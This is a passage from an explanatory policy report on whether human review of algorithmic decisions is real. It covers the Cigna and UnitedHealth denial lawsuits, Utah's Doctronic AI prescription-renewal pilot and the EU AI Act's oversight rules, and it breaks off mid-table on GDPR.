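Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's interpretation that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also accepted that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not oversee the algorithm.

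At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way. But it shows that a signature may not satisfy the condition if nobody reviewed the claim.

The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims and they had none to the contrary. Cigna had told one of them that her procedure code was "missing or invalid". Patients cannot easily tell which process rejected their claim, and the insurer has the records that would show it.

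By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the date of the next review

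UnitedHealth's case involves a less direct use of software. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. NaviHealth's nH Predict tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility.

UnitedHealth Group describes the process in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses nH Predict to help plan the patient's discharge and choose when to review the case. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director. Only medical directors can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they do so without relying on the tool.

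The plaintiffs, who sued in November 2023, argue that the tool took the doctors' place. Much of what people repeat about the case is still allegation:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to deny coverage | The plaintiffs allege it, UnitedHealth denies it, and the court has not decided |
| Insurers or reviewers reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed | The plaintiffs allege it, as Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*, notes |
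| Only medical directors deny coverage, and they do not rely on the tool | UnitedHealth's staff stated it in sworn declarations; the plaintiffs dispute it |
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | Senate investigators reported it in 2024, and the court cited their report |

The Senate figure is the strongest evidence against UnitedHealth, but it does not isolate the effect of the tool. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, and any of them could have raised the denial rate.

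Even if UnitedHealth's description is accurate, nH Predict could affect who loses coverage. Suppose the tool predicts that a patient will leave after 14 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 14. Another patient with the same needs but a forecast of 20 days would not be reviewed until day 20. A doctor might judge both files carefully and independently, but the forecast would still have determined when the doctor received each one, and no one could tell that from the signature on a denial.

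naviHealth has 122 medical directors and about 1,500 coordinators who review continued stays. To estimate how long a director can spend on a case, a regulator would also need to know how many cases the coordinators refer to the directors.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce more records (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). These include documents on the tool's purpose and expected savings, the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board, and how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined.

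The personnel records could be especially useful because they could show whether managers penalised coordinators whose patients stayed longer than the tool predicted. If so, the coordinators had little real authority to disagree with the tool. In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, ArentFox Schiff interprets the order as a sign that courts may force insurers to disclose the inner workings of such tools. That slightly overstates the order, because the magistrate judge did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules.

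The case was still in preparation in September 2026, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

### What the newer rules add

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already required a clinician to make medical denials. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires the clinician to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. It bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

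Since September 2025, Texas has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. An Arizona law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial personally and use independent judgement.

These state laws on who may deny a claim generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, even when the insurer running the plan uses the same software and doctors as it does for its other customers. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating such plans, which cover most American workers with insurance through their job.

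Federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans since 2024 to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review a medical denial before the plan issues it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in guidance that year that a plan may not end coverage in a nursing facility just because an algorithm predicted a certain length of stay. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of doing something very close to this.

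CMS began using a similar arrangement in traditional Medicare in January 2026. Under its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme, technology companies review requests in six states for selected services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. The companies can use AI to process requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

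WISeR contractors receive a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, with adjustments for quality. They therefore earn money when their clinicians refuse care, whereas Cigna could at least argue that it passed its savings on to clients. This makes independent checks of refusals more important than they would be if CMS paid a flat fee.

| Rule | What officials can examine | Does it require a record of the clinician's time on each case? |
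|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | The AI tool and the insurer's written policies | No |
| Texas's law | The reviewer's use of automated systems, at any time | No |
| Arizona's law | Whether a medical director personally reviewed the denial | No |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Case files, decisions and deadlines, through CMS audits | No, only the time from request to decision |
| WISeR | The contractor's decisions and how quickly it responds | No, only the response time |

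Medicare Advantage plans now have to publish their average and median decision times for prior authorization requests. These times include waiting in the queue, so they can show that a plan is slow but not that its doctors are rushing. For example, a request that waits six days and then gets ten seconds of a doctor's attention counts as taking six days.

A regulator with broad inspection powers could probably demand records of how long clinicians spent on their reviews anyway, if the insurer had kept them. It is unclear whether any regulator has yet fined an insurer under these rules because a clinician's review was too quick.

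### What time stamps can prove

Review time is unusually good evidence in insurance because the doctor works on a computer. The system can record when the doctor opened a file, which pages they viewed and when they signed, all before anyone has a reason to dispute the case. An official without medical training can tell that 1.2 seconds is too short to read a patient's history.

A very short review shows that the doctor did not read the file. A doctor who takes longer may still not have thought about it, since a file can be left open during lunch. Doctors can also read carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation, as radiologists did in the experiments with planted errors. The second Cigna doctor in van Terheyden's case cited his records and still got the answer wrong.

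Short times can mislead too. A doctor might spend an hour reading 50 files and then sign them all in ten seconds. If the log recorded only the signatures, the average would be 0.2 seconds per case, although the true average is more than a minute. A regulator therefore needs to know when the doctor opened each file as well as when they signed it.

A clerk or a computer can return a bill that is a duplicate or has no valid procedure code, and reviewing it would waste a doctor's time. A regulator should separate these cases from medical denials before calculating an average, or an insurer with many coding errors will look careless. But an insurer could relabel medical denials as coding problems to avoid the review. An official can check for this by reading a sample of the letters to see whether the reason given is "invalid code" or "not medically necessary".

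A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but insurers could satisfy it by making doctors wait before signing. It would be more useful for regulators to treat very short reviews as a reason to look further, then check whether the doctor opened the patient's records and what was in them.

### What appeals can and cannot show

The "90% error rate" that some posts attribute to the AI nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation about appeals. Even if the allegation is true, the figure is not an error rate for all denials. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) addressed the 90% claim after it spread online.

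Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 50 and reviewers reverse 45 of those. The reversal rate is 90%, but reviewers have found only 4.5% of all the denials to be wrong, and nobody has re-examined the other 950. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the unappealed denials may be lower than 90%. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or decide that a small bill is not worth the trouble.

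A reversal does not always mean that the first doctor made a mistake. The patient's doctor may send records that the first reviewer never had. In that case the reviewer may have judged the file reasonably, and the fault lies in a process that denied the claim without asking for more information. A low reversal rate is not reassuring if the insurer's own doctors hear the appeals. Van Terheyden, for example, lost his first appeal and won only when someone outside Cigna looked at the case.

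High reversal rates are still a good reason to investigate. A regulator can then draw a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed, and have independent clinicians review them. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this with requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week in June 2019. In a 2022 report, the inspector general estimated that 13% of these requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

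## Utah's agreement on AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying a system in which an AI recommends prescription renewals and, for now, a doctor approves each one. The state has agreed to a plan for withdrawing the doctor in stages, whereas rules on insurance denials require a doctor's involvement in every refusal indefinitely.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers free medical chats with an AI and video visits with doctors for $39. Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe, so Doctronic needed the state to waive that rule. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) can do this for individual companies through a regulatory sandbox, which lets them test products under temporary rules. The agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must also agree.

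The three parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, for a term of 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January.

### How a renewal works

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
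2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database.
3. A chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a problem, it refers the case to a doctor.
5. In the first phase, a doctor reviews the recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

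The patient can ask for a human at any point, and the pharmacist can refer a renewal back to one of the company's doctors. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It was originally allowed to renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford health policy professor Michelle Mello.

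When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years, so the study was of limited use to the state in predicting how renewals would go.

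### The three phases

| Phase | Cases, as the parties signed it | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase three the company also analyses the escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year. Each phase has benchmarks, including how often the doctor agrees with the AI, but the agreement doesn't set figures that Doctronic has to reach. As signed, it didn't require the company to get permission before moving to the next phase.

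Officials and the company have since described the phases differently. In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company described phase one as the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, which was stricter than the agreement it had signed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the original rule as 250 prescriptions in total, which would be easier to reach than 250 patients because one patient may renew several drugs.

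According to the FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the AI office has approved the move. This improves on a single total, under which a long run of routine blood pressure renewals could have ended advance review for blood thinners that the doctors had barely seen. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs can advance. Even so, 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of about one in a hundred.

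For phase two, the signed agreement requires a doctor to review every renewal for 1,000 patients, but the company plans to sample 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Changing this part of the agreement requires the written approval of the AI office's director. The FAQ's list of changes so far does not include a smaller sample, so full review still seems to be the rule. It is unclear whether the 1,000 patients now apply to each group of drugs or to all of them together.

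### Who does the checking

The reviewing doctors work for Doctronic. Each month the company tells the AI office how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. It also sends redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases and reports complaints and any harm it learns about.

The required figures do not include how long a doctor spent on each case, which was the most revealing number in the dispute over Cigna's denials. The AI office could ask for this figure, since the agreement lets the office request any other relevant information. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

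Doctronic wants to reach phase two, and the doctors who produce the agreement rate that would help it get there are its own employees. They may well be careful, but an outsider could not tell from the rate alone. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that supervision could become "rubber-stamp approval" and asked regulators to require records of when clinicians reject the AI's output. The monthly reports count those rejections but do not have to show what the doctor read before approving the rest.

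The state can check some things independently. Its AI office says it verifies the key figures, and state law requires it to audit companies during a pilot. The office also consulted clinicians before approving the agreement. However, five AI specialists oversee the programme and none is a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They can check whether Doctronic counted its disagreements correctly, but would need medical help to judge whether the doctors should have disagreed more often.

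After phase one, the pharmacist is the only professional who sees a routine renewal before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic has to label its renewals as coming from an AI and give pharmacists a direct line to its doctors. But the AI office says it designs these pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, so pharmacists have a new reason to be careful but no extra time to check renewals.

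### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal goes to the pharmacy under the licence of a doctor whom Doctronic employs or contracts. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber". The protection applies only if the doctor does not interact directly with a patient or another health care provider.

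A reasonable argument for this clause is that once the AI can issue renewals by itself, the named doctor may never see the file, and punishing that doctor for the AI's mistake would create the kind of moral crumple zone that Elish described. Patients can still sue, and the clause protects doctors only for the use of their names. It probably doesn't cover a doctor who reads a file in phase one and carelessly approves a dangerous renewal.

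The clause favours doctors who don't get involved. A named prescriber who phones a patient about a worrying answer, or calls the pharmacist to discuss it, may lose the protection for that renewal, while one who ignores the answer keeps it.

The AI office nevertheless promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order" in its FAQ and says the licensing standards for clinicians are untouched. That is hard to reconcile with an agreement in which the licensing authority gives up its sanctions against the named doctor. From phase two onwards, the named prescriber is only a nominal fallback when the AI issues a renewal. The doctor who reviews the case later may be a working fallback, but the patient could already be taking the drug by then.

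It was also unclear at first whether the company itself would be liable for injuries. Mello called the contract murky on this point, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Its FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

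### Results after five months

The state published the first five months of data in May 2026. The table converts the percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommended renewals | About 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information | 9% of recommended renewals | About 65 |
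| At least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate | 97% of recommended renewals | About 698 |
| The AI escalated the case to a doctor | 28% of requests | 280 |
| The doctor found the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | About 193 |
| The doctor found it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | About 87 |

These figures are encouraging for an early trial. When the first doctor hesitated, it was usually to ask for something like a laboratory result, which a second doctor usually thought unnecessary. The AI also seems to err on the side of caution, which the AI office welcomed.

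But the 97% figure is biased in the system's favor. A second doctor reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. To get a fairer figure, Doctronic would also have to give a second doctor a random sample of the 655 cases that the first doctor approved, since the second doctor might have objected to some of them.

Both doctors also judged the renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The office's own *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts lists the drugs a patient has received, but a full medical record may also contain test results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a note that a specialist stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, a conscientious reviewer may approve the renewal for the same reason the AI recommended it.

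The percentages do not show how long the doctors took or how many mistakes they and the AI both missed. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to use on its own. It wants evaluators to look for medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, clinically important problems that the AI missed, and worse results for underserved patients. It also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, which could raise the agreement rate without making the AI better.

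There is little direct evidence of harm. About three months after launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the AI office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its AI and its doctors and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the system's safeguards greatly limited the danger to typical users. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the absence of reported serious incidents is better evidence about the AI and doctor together than about the AI alone.

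Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. This would spare some patients an unnecessary wait for a doctor, but it would also change the system the doctors had been testing. The signed agreement does not require Doctronic to restart its count of reviewed cases after such a change. Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company alters an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

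### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the licensing division, but learned of the agreement only after the service had started. Its members argued that each renewal requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

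The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and invited the board to look at the data with them.

The reply answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but it did less to settle the board's larger concern, because the agreement phases out the review of every renewal. The American College of Physicians accepted that doctors were reviewing renewals in the current phase but objected to the next one. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe.

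The AI office made its best argument two weeks later, in its May memorandum. It argued that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board implied. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests and gives each one limited attention. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber. Replacing a rushed clinician with the AI might make some renewals safer if the AI asks every patient about side effects and the clinician does not.

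The memorandum also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, the pilot's main purpose. The AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or arrange a free video visit before renewing a prescription. It recommended instead that the company encourage patients to provide the record or have the visit, and document why any patient declined both. A strict requirement would have excluded some people who have no regular doctor, and they may have the most to gain from the service.

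The office justified the softer rule partly by saying that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for those taking certain blood thinners. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which has since come off the list along with butalbital, a headache drug. The board and other critics therefore appear to have won some useful changes, even though the state rejected the suspension.

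Relations have improved since April, and the medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. The state has also started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot and arranged for a third party to validate the company's data, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the board. It does not appear to have published the results of either.

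### Disagreement between doctors

A 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with each other. The AI's record would look normal if two doctors reading the same files disagreed about 9% of them, but poor if they disagreed about only 1%.

The AI office now expects companies in its healthcare sandbox to publish this comparison. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, a company sends the office data every month and a fuller report every quarter. A public report or announcement should accompany the quarterly one and disclose at least:

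- the pilot's current phase
- the date of each move to a new phase, and the results that justified it
- the rate of disagreement between the AI and human reviewers, compared with a measured rate of disagreement between humans
- a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI

The new rule requires much more than the monthly agreement rates in Doctronic's contract, which predates the rule and does not require a quarterly public report. The rule would make it harder for a company to present an impressive percentage without context, but it does not specify how to measure disagreement between humans, and the choice of method matters a lot.

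In its slides for the medical board, the state reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, but gave no figures. The second reviews in the five-month data cannot serve as a baseline for agreement between doctors, because they covered only cases the first doctor had questioned, and doctors are likely to disagree more about those than about a typical renewal. A better comparison would have two doctors independently judge the same random sample of cases before either sees the AI's recommendation.

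Utah has set firmer targets for a later pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The company's doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both have missed the first target, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

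A clear target stops a company from advancing on a vague claim of good performance, but it also puts more pressure on the reviewers. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases, so a doctor who questions a fifth renewal would hold up the entire pilot. If that doctor works for the company, the state needs some way to check the approvals as well as the objections.

### The pilot in late 2026

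Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the AI office does not appear to have announced a move to phase two by early December.

The original 12 months ended in October. In late October the office's FAQ still described any continuation as a decision the office had to make, and no extension appears to be public. State law requires the office to report the sandbox's findings and agreements to a committee of the Utah Legislature before 30 November each year. Federal regulators could also intervene. The FDA's exemption for decision support does not cover software that advises patients directly, and Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

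Utah has approved more pilots. August AI handles prescription renewals, as Doctronic and Legion do. Nolla Health's system is allowed to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams and similar products, and Expect Fitness is allowed to assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's programme by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

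The state has also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. New applications will have to pass a clinical and technical review by outside evaluators whom the AI office approves. This review should take place before any patient uses the system.

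## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and other general AI rules

Utah negotiates a separate agreement with each company, whereas the European Union's AI Act applies one oversight requirement to almost every system it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits. Under amendments made in July 2026, the requirement will apply to most of these systems from 2 December 2027, so no inspector has enforced it yet.

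The Act divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Typically, a software company designs the screen and an employer chooses who monitors it.

### What the provider must design in

Article 14 contains the main requirement for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

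The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| The overseer must be able to | What a provider can supply | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | A manual, known error rates, a monitoring screen | That the overseer notices an anomaly |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning or a training module | That awareness changes any decision |
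| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations of individual results | That the explanation helps in a given case |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | That the employer tolerates its use |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | A stop button | That the overseer presses it in time |

Few laws name a specific psychological bias, and the AI Act's drafters deserve credit for naming automation bias. But the Act only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, not to show that overseers resist it. Awareness alone seems a weak remedy, given that planted errors misled the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI.

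Article 14 also does not require a human to approve each decision. An overseer who watches a dashboard and can stop the system might be enough, depending on the risk. Spain's AI supervisory agency is stricter in its non-binding guide to human oversight. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and advises against relying on review afterwards because the harm may be hard to reverse (AESIA, 2025).

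### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They may work for the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

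Most of the benefit depends on the two checkers working "separately". Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, they will both confirm only 4% of false matches. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, they will both confirm 20%.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so the exception could remove the check where a wrong match would do the most harm.

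### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

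Competence and authority correspond to two of the six questions about a human fallback, and "support" could cover a third, whether the person has enough time and information. However, the article does not define support or set a maximum caseload or minimum review time, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could assign one qualified recruiter to oversee 3,000 rejections a week and argue that it had complied.

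An article from the privacy association IAPP reports that company teams tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever overruled the system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, relaxed a related duty. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they only have to support its development, and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The separate duty to give overseers the necessary training remains.

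### How a provider shows that it complies

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, credit and public benefits, the provider assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* calls this procedure "internal control", and it involves no outside body. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs.

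The rules are stricter for biometric systems, whose providers must use an independent assessor, called a notified body, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications. AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment.

National market surveillance authorities can check all this later by demanding the documentation. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, officials can also inspect premises, bring in outside experts and order a company to preserve its data. The power to preserve data could matter a great deal, because a deployer may otherwise delete its logs after six months, perhaps before a rejected applicant has complained.

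### What an inspector could learn about the overseer

Suppose an inspector visits an employer that uses software to rank job applicants. The provider's file describes the override button and the training course. The employer has the recruiter's certificate and a job description that authorizes them to overrule the ranking. These documents can show whether the recruiter is qualified and, at least formally, has authority, but not whether they opened the applications near the bottom of the ranking.

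The logs might help regulators check that a human is overseeing the system, but the Act does not require them to record what the overseer did. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

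An inspector can use even that short list to estimate how much time the checkers had for each match. If one pair of checkers confirmed 480 matches during a two-hour session, each of them had at most 15 seconds per match on average. That estimate would be wrong if they did some of the checking after the session ended, and the inspector might not be able to tell, because the article does not require the system to record when each person confirmed a match. The inspector also could not tell whether the second checker had seen the first one's answer.

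AESIA's guide goes further for other systems and recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the human finally took. An inspector could use these records to calculate how often each recruiter overruled the system's ranking, and compare recruiters. If a recruiter never overruled it in thousands of cases, that would justify more questions, although the recruiter might have been right to agree each time.

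The guide also describes a "forced error" mode, a form of seeded test. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark it as an error and enter the right dose. This comes much closer than the Act itself to measuring how well the overseer performs.

AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That is sensible for insulin, but the doctor will usually know it is a test. The result would show whether the doctor can catch an error when looking for one, but would be much weaker evidence of whether the doctor would catch one at the end of a long clinic. With hiring software, such tests could run more safely during normal work, because the applicants could be fictitious and no real person would be rejected.

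### Checklists or experiments

Before inspectors can use any of this evidence, someone has to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes of testing for it. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and trained, and that there is a stop button. At the other, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

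A nominal overseer could pass every item on that checklist. An experiment would be much harder to pass, but it needs people who know how to design one, and its results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since a software update or a change of staff could make the old result useless. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

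This compromise is practical, but a checklist about documents will often give a clear answer that is wrong. Regulators would therefore need another trigger for the experiment, such as complaints or an implausibly low override rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the company can justify its choices afterwards.

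### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
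| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |

The exemption for older systems is broad. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers, and neither the provider's nor the deployer's oversight duties will apply. Software rarely stays the same for long, so many systems may lose the exemption within a few years. But the exemption gives providers a reason to delay redesigns, including ones that would make their products easier to oversee.

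### A standard still in draft

Providers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By that update, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

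The standard on human oversight is a draft, prEN 18229-3. A single document used to cover human oversight, logging and transparency, but a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now shows a separate draft for each. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and is not specific to any sector. It may therefore be less useful to an employer deciding how many cases to give each reviewer.

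To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that some drafts could skip the final vote if the public enquiry is positive. The committee would then address comments in the next version. Even if reviewers object that the oversight draft accepts training records in place of evidence that overseers catch errors, the first published version could still have that flaw, and providers who followed it would still get the presumption of conformity.

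### Three other designs

Several general rules on automated decisions already apply while the AI Act's oversight duties wait.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When a human matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Companies may make significant decisions solely by automation only under listed exceptions |
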